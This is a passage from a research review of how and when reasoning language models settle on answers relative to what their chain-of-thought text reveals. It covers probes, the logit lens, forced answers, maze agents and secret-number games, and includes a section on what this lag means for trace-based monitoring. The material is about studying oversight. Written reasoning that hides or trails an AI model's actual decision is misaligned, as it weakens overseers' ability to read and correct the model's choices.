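Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, apply this method along whole traces. They studied sixteen open-weight models on three sets of mathematics problems and one of science questions. Every 16 tokens, they sampled 16 continuations and recorded the share $p_k(a)$ that ended in each answer $a$. Commitment is the first point from which one answer keeps a share of at least $\tau$ until the end:

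$$k_{\text{commit}} = \min\{k : \exists\, a \text{ such that } p_j(a) \ge \tau \text{ for all } j \ge k\}$$

They set $\tau$ to 0.8. This definition needs no answer key, but it still tracks particular answers. A summary such as entropy would lose that information because it measures only how spread out the probabilities are. If the shares for 12 and 18 move from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.2 and 0.8, the entropy stays the same even though the favoured answer has changed.

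On average, commitment came earlier in models trained to follow instructions than in their base versions, and later at higher sampling temperatures. The temperature effect is expected, because a higher temperature makes unlikely continuations more probable.

Sixteen continuations give a noisy estimate. Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Forking Fast*, examined this noise in two models with 8 billion parameters on 100 multiple-choice questions. They found that it behaves like ordinary sampling error, so an answer's estimated share has a standard error of

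$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{S}}$$

where $p$ is its true share and $S$ is the number of continuations. For an answer with a true share of 0.5, the error is 0.125 with 16 continuations, 0.035 with 200 and 0.016 with 1,000.

This noise can make commitment look later than it is, as accidental errors do in a series of forced answers. If an answer's true share is constant at 0.9, its estimated share from 16 continuations falls below the 0.8 threshold about 7% of the time. In Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues' study, traces from the most accurate combinations of model and task averaged 240 tokens, or about 15 measurements. In a trace of that length, at least one measurement would fall below the threshold by chance roughly two times in three.

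In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024), Bigelow and colleagues sampled hundreds of continuations per position and obtained mostly smooth curves with a few sharp changes. They call these changes forking points because a single token can lead the text to a different outcome. Much of the fluctuation in smaller samples was therefore noise rather than a real change in the model's likely outcome at every word.

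The method takes a lot of compute. The study generated 1.77 billion tokens, mostly to obtain reliable reference curves. Pooling neighbouring positions between detected forking points reduces the number of samples needed, but it didn't help at the largest forks, which matter most for determining when commitment occurs.

Resampling may give some information about whether an answer is correct, which cross-run similarity did not. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) describes cutting a trace partway through and generating a new ending. The original answer was more likely to reappear when it was correct, though wrong answers can reappear too.

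### Do the hidden states reflect what is still open?

The text so far determines both the hidden states and the probability of every continuation, so the hidden states might contain a readable estimate of those probabilities. In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to predict the whole distribution of outcomes from a single hidden state, whereas the probes described earlier predict one particular answer.

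The experiment used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on ten algebra word problems. One set of probes predicted Llama's outcomes from its own hidden states, and a comparison set predicted them from the hidden states of Gemma-2-2B as it processed the same text. If the words alone were enough to predict Llama's outcomes, both sets should have worked about equally well. At layer 8, the prediction error (measured as KL divergence, where 0 is perfect) was 0.11 with Llama's states and 0.19 with Gemma's. Always predicting the most common outcome gave an error of 0.85.

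Most of the useful information was therefore available to a model that had only read the text. The remaining gap suggests that Llama's states contain something specific to Llama, but Gemma is also smaller and may represent the problems less well. Zur and colleagues also held out individual tokens for testing rather than whole questions. Neighbouring tokens usually have similar outcome distributions, so a probe could do well partly by recognizing the passage.

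The same study tested whether steering works better while the model could still give different answers. Zur and colleagues chose four questions on which the model gave its most common answer in only four to six of ten runs. For each target answer, they computed a difference-of-means direction and added it from a chosen token onwards. They then sampled ten continuations and counted how much more often the target answer appeared than without steering.

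In one question, the model had to find the profit or loss on a book that cost 25.00 and sold for 25.75. The correct answer is a 3% profit, but the model wrote that it would calculate "the loss" and ended with a 3% loss. Steering towards the correct answer often worked before the word "loss". At that word, the unsteered probability of the correct answer dropped sharply, and the success rate of steering fell to nearly zero.

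Across the tokens of this trace, steering success correlated with the unsteered probability of the target answer at 0.57, both on a logarithmic scale. The average correlation over the four questions was 0.64. Steering seems to have strengthened an outcome that was already possible more easily than it created a new one.

It is less clear why steering stopped producing the alternative answer. The hidden states may have become harder to shift, or the model may have been following its own text, since "3% profit" fits badly after it has written that it will calculate a loss. Either way, failure to steer late in a trace doesn't show that the answer was settled earlier. The four questions were also chosen because the model was uncertain about them, so they can't show how steering behaves when a model favours one answer from the start.

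### Uncertainty before the first word

Vera (2026), in *Intention Collapse*, proposes cheaper measures that need only one pass through the prompt. They describe the model just before it writes its first token, and two of them need no labels. One is the entropy of the next-token probabilities:

$$H = -\sum_v p(v) \log_2 p(v)$$

If "First" and "Let's" each have a probability of 0.5, the entropy is 1 bit, even if both openings always lead to the same answer. If "Let's" is certain, the entropy is 0, although the answer may still be undecided. Vera therefore treats the measure as describing how varied the immediate continuation is, and warns that small changes at the end of the prompt can alter it.

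The results fit this caution. Vera tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on three benchmarks. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered entropy in Mistral-7B and raised it in Llama-3.1-8B, but greatly improved both models' accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Entropy also only weakly predicted success on individual questions. For multiple-choice questions, Vera suggests restricting the calculation to the option letters, which would bring it closer to measuring uncertainty about the answer.

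Effective dimensionality, the other label-free measure, describes how widely the hidden states for different questions spread out. If $\lambda_j$ is the variance along the $j$-th principal direction, then

$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

Two directions with variances of 5 and 5 give a dimensionality of 2, while variances of 9 and 1 give about 1.2. With 200 questions, the result can't exceed 199, however many numbers each hidden state contains. The measure compares different questions rather than repeated runs of one, so it can't be calculated for a single question or show whether the model has settled on an answer to it.

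## Measuring agreement and delay between internal state and emitted answer

A researcher can compare the hidden states of a single run with its text by checking, at every step, whether the eventual answer is present internally and whether it has already appeared in the text. These two yes-or-no results put each step into one of four categories.

| | Not yet in the text | Already in the text |
|---|---|---|
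| Absent internally | Neither | Output only |
| Present internally | Internal only | Both |

Agreement is the share of steps that fall into "neither" or "both". As formulas, agreement and the lead are

$$A = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{1}[z_t = m_t], \qquad L = t_{\text{out}} - t_{\text{int}}$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps, $z_t$ is 1 if the internal reading contains the answer at step $t$ and 0 otherwise, and $m_t$ is defined the same way for the text. Internal commitment occurs at step $t_{\text{int}}$ and output commitment at step $t_{\text{out}}$.

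If the internal and written answers each switch on once and stay on, then agreement is $A = 1 - |L|/T$, where $L$ is the delay and $T$ is the length of the trace, both in steps. A delay of four steps gives an agreement of 0.5 in a trace of eight steps but 0.9 in a trace of 40. Agreement is also the same whether the internal or the written answer came first.

### An eight-step trace

In this invented example, a readout assigns the eventual answer the probabilities below. The answer first appears in the text at step 3 and is stated as final at step 7.

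| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal probability | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Present at threshold 0.3 | no | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Present at threshold 0.7 | no | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Mentioned in the text so far | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

At a threshold of 0.3, step 2 is internal only and step 3 is output only. The other six steps match, so agreement is 0.75. But a broken readout that reported the answer as present at every step would also match the text six times out of eight. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement $A_e$ that two unrelated series with the same totals would reach on average. Both series contain the answer at six of the eight steps, so $A_e = 0.75^2 + 0.25^2 = 0.625$, and

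$$\kappa = \frac{A - A_e}{1 - A_e} = \frac{0.75 - 0.625}{1 - 0.625} \approx 0.33$$

The broken readout would have a kappa of 0.

The lead depends on which internal date and which written date the researcher chooses:

| Internal date | Lead over the first mention | Lead over the declaration |
|---|---|---|
| First crossing of 0.3 (step 2) | +1 | +5 |
| Stable crossing of 0.3 (step 4) | −1 | +3 |
| Crossing of 0.7 (step 5) | −2 | +2 |

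At a threshold of 0.7, agreement is again 0.75, but both mismatches are now output only. The same trace could therefore support a claim that the internal answer came five steps early or two steps late, depending only on the threshold.

### Belief-CoT Agreement

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, compared the internal state with the written trace in nine open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They used seven benchmarks covering mathematics, logic, planning, science and general knowledge. They split each trace into steps at line breaks, transition words and sentence endings. At the end of each step, they used the logit lens to read the probability of the correct answer's token, and counted the answer as present internally if that probability exceeded 0.3. They counted the answer as written once its text had appeared anywhere in the trace.

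Their Belief-CoT Agreement is the share of matching steps, and their Convergence Timing Gap is the lead in steps. Agreement averaged 61.9% and ranged from 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B on ProsQA, a planning task built on made-up words, to 91.6% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge.

Li and colleagues also ran five detectors over the traces, which fired 168,302 times. A single step can set off several of them.

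| Mismatch type | What the detector looks for | Share of firings |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulated steps | A mismatch at which the internal probability changes by less than 0.02 | 58.0% |
| Hidden reasoning | A large change in the internal probability with no change in the text label | 19.9% |
| Contradictory states | A high-confidence conflict between the internal reading and the text label | 15.5% |
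| Silent error correction | A run of mismatches followed by agreement | 5.2% |
| Premature convergence | Internal commitment at least two steps before the text | 1.4% |

They interpret the 58.0% as text written after the model had already settled on its answer. The way they measured the internal state and the emitted answer makes this interpretation less certain than it looks.

The internal reading and the text label both track only the correct answer, so neither tracks the wrong answer a model is going to give. Suppose a model settles on a wrong answer at step 1 and writes it at step 20. If the correct answer never appears in the internal reading or the text, every step counts as "neither", and measured agreement is perfect despite the 19-step delay. Such cases could be common, since the five models that Li and colleagues tested both with and without reasoning averaged 68.6% accuracy with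 reasoning, which means about three in ten traces ended in a wrong answer.

String matching can also mark the answer as written too early, for instance when a model restates the options. The results on MMLU-Pro, which has lettered options, fit this explanation. The Convergence Timing Gap was negative there, meaning the text label came first. Agreement was between 89% and 92% for four models and between 12% and 26% for the other five. Qwen2.5-14B scored 19.3% and Qwen2.5-32B 89.7%. If the text label switches on at the first step, agreement is the share of steps where the internal reading is above the threshold, so a reading that stays on one side of the threshold would produce a very high or very low score.

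The lens can also lag behind the text. In one of the paper's examples, Qwen2.5-14B had to find a minimum value. It derived a bound of 16 in step 2, but the lens gave the answer a probability of 0.00 there. In step 3 the model wrote that the minimum value was therefore 16, and the probability rose to 1.00. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the lens may detect commitment to an answer token but miss knowledge of the solution.

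These problems matter most for confabulated steps, because the detector for those steps requires a mismatch and a flat probability, but not a high probability. If a trace lists the correct option in its first sentence and the internal probability then stays at 0.02 for six steps, all six could count as confabulated even though the model has not committed to an answer.

Gemma 3 27B compresses its output scores, which kept the hidden-reasoning, contradiction and error-correction detectors below their thresholds, so all 5,880 of its mismatches counted as confabulated. Li and colleagues treat this as an artefact of one model and note that confabulated steps still made up 56.5% of firings with Gemma excluded.

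Another of the paper's figures suggests that the problem may be wider. Across 70 combinations of model and benchmark, 85.4% of 103,218 confabulated steps came from traces without premature convergence. If the two detectors use the same threshold and the answer eventually appears in the text, each of these traces can contain at most one "internal only" step, because a lead of two steps would count as premature convergence. With roughly 15,000 traces in total, "internal only" steps could then account for at most 15,000 of the about 88,000 steps. The rest would be "output only" steps or would come from traces that never wrote the correct answer. The calculation isn't conclusive, because the paper uses a threshold of 0.8 in one example of premature convergence, and a stricter threshold would allow more "internal only" steps.

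Some confabulated steps do fit the name. In a subset of 314 traces with 1,704 confabulated steps, the average internal probability was 0.851, and two thirds of the steps were above 0.8. Li and colleagues emphasise that the committed answer never changed during these steps, but they selected steps where the probability changed by less than 0.02, which almost guarantees this result. Requiring the probability to be high as well as flat would show how many of all the confabulated steps fit the name.

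### Checks on the internal reading

Li and colleagues compared the logit lens with Patchscopes, which transplants a hidden state into another run. The two methods agreed on about 75% of 8,864 steps. In nearly all the rest, Patchscopes decoded the correct answer and the lens did not. Li and colleagues conclude that the lens is conservative and that true agreement between internal state and text is at least as high as they report. This doesn't follow, because missing an answer lowers agreement only if the text already contains that answer. If the text doesn't contain it yet, the miss changes the step from "internal only" to "neither", which raises agreement.

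A tuned lens gave the same yes-or-no reading as the logit lens on at least 99.2% of steps in four combinations of model and benchmark. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because both lenses return only candidates for the next token.

Average agreement for the eight models other than Gemma 3 27B also differs between the threshold test and the main results. It stayed at about 55.6% as the threshold varied from 0.1 to 0.5, but it is 62.7% in the main results. The choice of threshold can't explain the difference, because the test included 0.3, the value used in the main results.

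To test whether the answer's direction in the hidden state affects the output, Li and colleagues subtracted it:

$$\tilde h = h - \alpha\,(h \cdot \hat d)\,\hat d$$

Here $\hat d$ is the unembedding direction of the correct answer's token. Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes the component exactly, and the larger values they tried (3, 5 and 10) reverse and enlarge it. They report the strength with the largest effect on the answer's probability. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on 20 ProsQA questions, up to 55% of answers switched between correct and incorrect. On GPQA Diamond, no more than 10% switched for any model. Some of the altered outputs became repeated fragments of the answer word, which shows that the direction helps the model write that word but doesn't show when the model settled on it.

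The researchers ran two further tests of whether a trace needs its confabulated steps. Cutting a trace at such a step and forcing an answer gave accuracy 7.8 percentage points higher than cutting at a random step. But they cut at the confabulated step with the highest internal probability for the correct answer, so higher accuracy was to be expected. The advantage over cutting one or two steps away was 2.8 points, and it disappeared on MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond.

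In the other, more informative test, Li and colleagues replaced one step of the full trace with text of the same length from a different trace. Replacing a confabulated step lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, while replacing a nearby or random step lowered it by about 2 points. Confabulated steps therefore seem to matter less than others on average, though the model usually doesn't need any single step. PrOntoQA, a logic task, was an exception, with a loss of 8.8 points.

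### Probe, forced answer and monitor compared

Boppana and colleagues avoid two of these problems by scoring every method against the model's own final answer and by using a second language model instead of string matching to read the text. Their main experiments used DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and gpt-oss-120b. They trained attention probes on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of a broad knowledge test, and applied the same probes to GPQA Diamond.

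On MMLU, the probe and the forced answer predicted DeepSeek-R1's final answer well from the start of the trace, while the monitor could identify it only later. On GPQA Diamond, all three started close to chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when a model is already confident in its answer but keeps writing without revealing it.

They measure this by plotting each method's accuracy along the trace and taking the average difference between the slopes:

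| Model and test | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| gpt-oss-120b, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The score measures how much the gap between the probe's accuracy and the monitor's narrows over the trace. It does not measure the probe's lead or the share of the text that is performative. Suppose the probe's accuracy rises from 80% to 98% over the whole trace while the monitor's rises from 40% to 98%. The gains are 18 and 58 points, so the score is about 0.40. If the probe instead rises from 40% to 90% and the monitor from 20% to 70%, both gain 50 points and the score is 0, although the monitor is 20 points behind throughout.

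Some of the gap on MMLU may also come from the monitor's prompt, which instructed it to treat a review of the options as neutral and to prefer "N/A" to an early guess. The probe always had to pick one of four options, so it could be right by chance at stages where the monitor abstained.

The probes were less accurate on GPQA Diamond than on MMLU (67.8% against 88.0% for DeepSeek-R1, averaged over all positions). A weaker probe would narrow the gap between probe and monitor, but forced answers, which needed no training, produced the same contrast. The choice of probe still matters a great deal. On MMLU, a linear probe that read one token at a time reached only 31.9%, compared with 28.2% for an attention probe trained on random labels.

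The answer was also harder to decode early in smaller models. Average probe accuracy on MMLU was 55.4% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and 73.4% for a 32-billion-parameter one. The monitor's accuracy was closer to the probe's in the smaller models, particularly in the first half of the trace. These results fit the idea that difficulty depends on the model as well as the question, since a small model may need to reason through a question that a large one can answer from memory.

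Boppana and colleagues also tested using the probe to stop reasoning early. When they stopped DeepSeek-R1's reasoning as soon as the probe's confidence reached 95%, the probe's answers kept 97% of the original accuracy on MMLU and saved 68% of the tokens. On GPQA Diamond, a threshold of 80% also kept 97% of the accuracy and saved 50% of the tokens. The abstract instead gives savings of up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA Diamond, so the exact figures are uncertain.

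### When an agent settles on a move

These multiple-choice questions each require one answer. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead studies repeated decisions by gpt-oss-20b in a maze drawn in text. The model had to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. At every turn it saw the whole 9-by-9 grid, reasoned, and moved left, right, up or down.

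For each of 1,276 decisions, researchers made the model choose a move at up to 80 points in its reasoning trace and treated the last change in its choice as the point of commitment. The median decision settled 49% of the way through the trace, and a median of 50.6% of the reasoning, or 524 tokens, came afterwards. The model's preference changed six times on average before it settled. Even when the model gave its eventual move a probability above 0.9, there was an 8.9% chance that its preference would change at least once more.

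As in the eight-step trace, how far the text trailed commitment depends on what counts as giving the answer. Words such as "up" and "left" appeared as explicit answers 29 times before commitment and 1,751 times after it. But the text first mentioned a candidate move at a median of 30% of the way through the trace, and only 37.0% of decisions had settled before that mention. Typically, the text mentioned a candidate, the forced move stabilised, and the text then stated a conclusion.

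Okcu and colleagues could identify when the text reached that conclusion in 753 of the 1,276 decisions (59%). The forced move had settled earlier in 99.87% of those, with a median lead of 523 tokens. This order is unsurprising, because a model that has just written that it will go up will almost always choose "up" when forced. Their rule for locating the written conclusion also requires that no later sentence mention a different move, which tends to make that point later. The size of the lead is the useful result, but it applies only to decisions with an identifiable conclusion.

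Some early commitments may reflect a default. Before any reasoning, the model gave its eventual move an average probability of 0.66 when that move was "right", compared with 0.14 when it was "up" or "down". Decisions to go right also settled earliest, after a median of 39% of the trace. If the model defaults to "right" and ends up choosing it, the last-change rule can date commitment to before the model has worked anything out.

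Settling on a move rarely involved correcting a mistake about the maze. In a smaller sample, Okcu and colleagues asked the model about nearby walls, the key and the door at each stage. Accuracy was 82.8% before commitment and 83.0% after it. Across 682 changes of preferred move, the correctness of any of these reports changed only 14 times. In three cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction but still moved into it.

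The belief-action gap of the title measures this kind of failure. The researchers used probes to estimate where the model represented itself to be, inferred from its choices how much it valued each position, and calculated how much value the chosen move gave up compared with the best one. With reasoning, the model's moves became more consistent with its decoded beliefs, and the average gap fell from 0.467 to 0.268. However, the beliefs became harder to decode, as the probes identified the exact position in 13.1% of cases after reasoning, compared with 34.8% before.

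Okcu and colleagues then tried to change the move, and editing the text worked much better than editing the hidden states. They added a sentence saying that, on a second look at the grid, the correct move was the model's second choice. The forced move switched in every case where the eventual move had a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases where it had at least 0.95. A neutral sentence of similar form changed it in 9.6% of cases. Steering the hidden states of the last 12 reasoning tokens had a success rate of 3.6%, the same as a random push. Replacing those states with ones from another decision produced the intended move in 20.8% of pairs.

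### Difficulty, model family and late checks

Boppana and colleagues link the timing of commitment mainly to difficulty, while Scalena and colleagues link it mainly to the model family. Much of this disagreement may come from which questions each group kept. The contrast between MMLU and GPQA Diamond depends heavily on questions that a model can answer almost at once, and Scalena and colleagues filter out most of these before measuring.

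Their results also overlap more than their summaries suggest. The two models in Boppana and colleagues' study scored very differently on the hard test (0.012 and 0.227), so difficulty alone can't explain the difference. Scalena and colleagues suggest that complex tasks may produce less performative reasoning because the model spends more of the trace choosing between options.

Okcu and colleagues held the model and the task constant, so model family could not affect their comparison. The model committed after a median of 32% of the trace in the shortest quarter of traces and 60% in the longest. If longer traces reflect harder decisions, this is evidence that difficulty affects when a single model commits. Li and colleagues also found larger differences between benchmarks than between their four main models, but the problems with string matching make that comparison less reliable. Difficulty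 and family probably both matter. A fair comparison of their effects would give several families the same questions, keep the ones that need no reasoning, and measure difficulty separately for each model.

The dispute over late checking concerns sentences such as "Wait, let me reconsider". Boppana and colleagues used their monitor to mark such turning points in DeepSeek-R1's MMLU traces. In 215 of 522 traces, the probe was at least 90% confident throughout. Those traces had 0.020 turning points per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. For gpt-oss-120b, the rates were 0.053 and 0.096. Boppana and colleagues conclude that turning points usually express real uncertainty, and they write in their abstract that turning points occur almost exclusively in responses with large internal shifts. The abstract overstates the result, because the high-confidence traces still had turning points at about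 half the rate of the others.

The turning points also did not reliably coincide with changes in the probe's output. On MMLU, DeepSeek-R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider in the ten steps after a shift of 20 percentage points as in other stretches. There was no such relationship on GPQA Diamond, and the results varied with the window size and the shift size.

Scalena and colleagues found that checks after the commitment boundary rarely change the forced answer. This is compatible with the lower rate of turning points in confident traces, because a model can recheck more often when it is uncertain even if many of its checks confirm the answer it already has.

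Those confirmations are real checks only if they could have caught an error. An accountant who adds up a correct column twice gets the same total both times, but the second addition could have revealed a mistake. Cutting the text after the boundary can't distinguish such a check from repetition that checks nothing, because the forced answer is the same in both cases. Scalena and colleagues add that a step may shift probability between answers without changing the top one, and that later text may help the model calibrate its confidence or handle follow-up questions.

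The sentence experiment in the maze shows that late text can still influence a nearly settled choice when the text contradicts that choice. A direct test of checking would plant an error in the reasoning before the boundary and measure how often the model identifies the error in its own later text.

### What a delay means for monitoring

Someone reading a trace as it appears may learn the answer well after the model has settled on it. In the maze, the typical delay was about 500 tokens. A monitor meant to influence the decision before it is made would therefore need a signal other than the announced conclusion. The conclusion can still help block a bad action, because it usually appears before the trace ends and the agent doesn't move until then.

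Reasoning can be necessary even when the delay is long. On ProsQA, the models that Li and colleagues tested got almost nothing right without reasoning and scored above 94% with it, yet agreement was below 40% for every model. Li and colleagues argue more generally that reasoning helps most where the text is least informative about timing, citing a correlation of −0.42 between agreement and the gain from reasoning. Without ProsQA, the correlation is +0.09, so the finding is mostly about that one task.

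A delay between a model's internal commitment to an answer and its announcement of that answer isn't evidence of deception. Boppana and colleagues point out that developers train reasoning models mainly to reach correct final answers. A relevant and accurate trace helps with that, but announcing a conclusion promptly brings no reward, so such training would be expected to produce long traces that don't mention an early commitment. The delay also doesn't show that the stated reasons are false. A monitor looking for flawed logic has to know whether the written steps produced the answer, and the timing of the announcement isn't enough to determine that.

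Reading the hidden states can shorten the delay, and Boppana and colleagues recommend it as a supplement to reading the text. But high internal confidence can be premature. In one of their examples, DeepSeek-R1 had to predict the output of a line of Python 3 code. The probe assigned 90% confidence to an answer that would have been right for Python 2. At step 38 the model took the version number into account, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed. A monitor that treated the 90% reading as the model's decision would have recorded the wrong answer.

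The text can also mislead when it mentions a candidate before the model has settled on any answer. This happened in most of the maze decisions, so a monitor that treats the first move mentioned as the model's choice will often identify a choice before the model has made one.

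## How an answer can be expressed before it is settled

In most of the maze decisions that Okcu and colleagues studied, the text mentioned a move before the model's choice had settled. Mentioning a move is not the same as giving an answer, though, and a simple argument suggests that a model can never give an answer before it has settled on one:

1. A selection rule picks every token from probabilities that the model computes from its hidden state.
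2. The hidden state must therefore already have favoured the answer that the model writes.
3. To favour an answer is to have settled on it.

If this argument is right, output commitment can't come before internal commitment, and every negative lead is a measurement error. The first premise is true of ordinary text generation, but the other two are false.

### Possible, favoured and settled

A hidden state that gives "yes" a probability of 0.55 and "no" 0.45 favours "yes", but sampling from those probabilities still picks "no" 45% of the time. The emitted answer can therefore differ from the one the hidden state favours.

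Shkolnikov tested this with Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. He gave them a twenty-line equipment log and asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether a log with seven warnings recorded more than five. For each question, he measured the probabilities of both answers before sampling one. Both models sometimes gave the false answer when the true one was more probable. The sampling settings mattered because they discard unlikely tokens before the draw. The false answer remained after this step in 123 of 480 states for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen, and in those states about one in five sampled answers was false. Some of these false answers may have been more probable than the true ones.

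Even greedy selection can produce the less probable answer, because it compares tokens rather than answers. If "no" has a probability of 0.40, "yes" 0.35 and "Yes" 0.25, a greedy model writes "no" even though the two forms of "yes" have a combined probability of 0.60.

The third premise fails even when the model writes the answer it favours. If a prompt requires an answer when the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.55, greedy selection always produces "yes", even though one more sentence of reasoning could reverse the preference. Such reversals were common in Zhang, Chen and colleagues' even-sum task.

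An answer can be tested for being settled at a given point by checking whether nearly all continuations sampled from that point end in the same answer. If the model is about to write an answer with probability 0.55 and will stick to whatever it writes, the answer isn't settled, because the remaining continuations end in other answers. A defender of the argument could reply that under greedy selection the prompt determines the whole trace, so the answer was fixed all along. That definition is less useful because it makes every greedy answer settled before the model has written a word, including the result of a long calculation it hasn't started, so "settled" no longer distinguishes anything.

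The last-change rule can miss an answer that was expressed before it was settled. Suppose a model writes "yes" at a probability of 0.55 and then favours "yes" until the end. The rule dates commitment to just before the word or earlier, so it gives a positive lead. But the preference may have lasted only because the model had written "yes".

### The secret-number game

Twenty questions is a clear example of how a model can give an answer it had not already chosen. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) discussed a version in which a user asks a chatbot to think of an object and then tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. A human player would pick an object and remember it. Shanahan and colleagues argued that a chatbot instead produces each reply to fit the earlier ones. They described the objects that still fit as existing "in superposition",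 with each reply ruling some of them out.

They also suggested a check in which the user regenerates the reply where the chatbot reveals its object. If the chatbot sometimes names a different object that also fits, they argued, it can't have chosen one at the start. They gave no counts, and an occasional difference wouldn't be conclusive, because sampling could also make the chatbot misreport an object it had chosen. A wide spread of objects would be much harder to explain that way.

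Shkolnikov ran a more controlled version. He gave his two models ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". His test program inserted "DONE" itself, along with the replies to five later questions, so every repetition of a game had identical text until he asked which option the model had chosen. Identical text produces identical hidden states, so if one run then answers 3 and another answers 7, the two runs did not differ until the number was selected.

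The models' answers were spread across the ten options. But when the text included the line "Your secret choice for this game is index 8", both models gave that option about 99.9% of the probability. They also recovered the number listed at the chosen position in all 160 cases. The models could therefore answer consistently with a secret choice once the text stated it.

Shkolnikov uses the term "deferred commitment" for a researcher's error, treating a later report as proof of an earlier choice, and not for a kind of commitment in the model. His argument from identical states rules out choices that differ between runs, but not a choice that all runs share. The models could have settled on option 7 every time if they had given it nearly all the probability, but the spread across ten options is evidence against that.

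Shkolnikov criticizes *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which used a similar game. After each turn, Luo, Xu and colleagues copied the conversation, asked the model in the copy which target it had selected, and treated the reply as its internal belief. At temperature 0, GPT-4o's reply changed on 43% of turns in the number game, and they concluded that its hidden goal had drifted. In Shkolnikov's game, similar changes appeared when the text contained no choice and almost vanished when it did. He attributes the changes to the new text, because each added question produces a new hidden state from which the model composes an answer. In his basic game, the questions also ruled out every option but one, so a model could change its report just by following the clues.

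Luo and colleagues also trained Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct to keep its probabilities close to those in its first report. The rate of change fell from 37% to 14%, although 95% of dialogues still contained at least one change. Even perfectly stable reports would not show that the model had chosen a number, because this training also rewards probabilities that stay spread across all ten numbers.

*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) formally proves a related limit. Suppose the conversation so far fits both "cat" and "cot", and the player guesses the letter A. The correct reply depends on which word is the secret. A model that sees only the public conversation gives each reply the same probability in both cases, so it can't guarantee the right reply for both words. The proof assumes that either word could be the secret, so it rules out choices that vary between games but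 not a fixed default, such as always playing "cat", which needs no memory.

A reasoning model can choose a word in its private trace, but standard chat interfaces discard that trace, and the choice with it, before the next turn. Baldelli and colleagues report that giving an agent a private record that lasts between turns restores consistency. Shanahan and colleagues had already suggested in a footnote that the object could be recorded in a hidden monologue.

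### How writing an answer can settle it

In the secret-number game, the number starts as one of ten possibilities and becomes stable once it is in the text. Shkolnikov selected an option by sampling and placed it in the conversation. The models' later preference followed it in about 99% of branches. When he asked the models why they had chosen it, their explanations also fitted it.

Writing an answer can make the model more likely to stick to it, because the answer becomes part of the input and training has taught the model to continue texts coherently. A "no" sampled with probability 0.45 can therefore have a probability close to 1 a sentence later, without any new evidence for it. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) proposes a similar mechanism for errors, in which repeating a wrong answer strengthens its association with the context.

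Repeating the number is also correct in this game, because only the record determines which secret number is right. A factual question is more informative, because the model could detect that its first answer was wrong.

Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, tested Qwen3-VL-8B-IT, a model that accepts images as well as text, on 200 questions from MathVista, a test of visual mathematics. After the model reasoned and answered, they asked it to reason further and answer again, over several rounds, with all the earlier text kept in the conversation. They added up the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens, a sum that approaches 0 as the answer becomes certain. This sum was clearly below 0 in the first round and close to 0 from the second round onwards. Accuracy did not improve to match, and Welch and colleagues conclude that the model was only becoming more committed to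 repeating itself.

This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the written answer, because the earlier reasoning also stayed in the conversation. A masking experiment in the same paper comes closer. In 3,900 cases from OK-VQA, a test that combines images with general knowledge, Welch and colleagues replaced every mention of the eventual answer in the reasoning with a mask and recalculated that answer's probability. They then measured how well these probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

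| Condition | OK-VQA | MathVista |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.498 | 0.522 |
| Reasoning | 0.141 | 0.115 |
| Reasoning with answer mentions masked | 0.475 | 0.200 |
| Reasoning with random tokens masked | 0.210 | −0.032 |

On OK-VQA, masking the answer recovered most of the loss caused by reasoning. This fits the idea that writing an answer raises its probability whether or not it is right. The recovery was much smaller on MathVista, where masking may also have damaged the calculation. A trace can also lead towards an answer without naming it, and masking doesn't remove that influence.

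Three years earlier, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) had described a similar tendency towards consistency in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 1,500 yes-or-no questions about whether a number was prime, whether any US senator fitted two descriptions, or whether a series of flights connected two cities. GPT-4 began 95.67% of its answers with "Yes" or "No", and ChatGPT 98.40%. GPT-4 answered 16.6% of the questions correctly and ChatGPT 39.87%, and both supported their wrong answers with false claims. For instance, GPT-4 wrote that 9677 isn't prime because it equals 13 × 745. When the researchers showed each model its own false claims in a new conversation, GPT-4 identified 87% of them as false and ChatGPT 67%.

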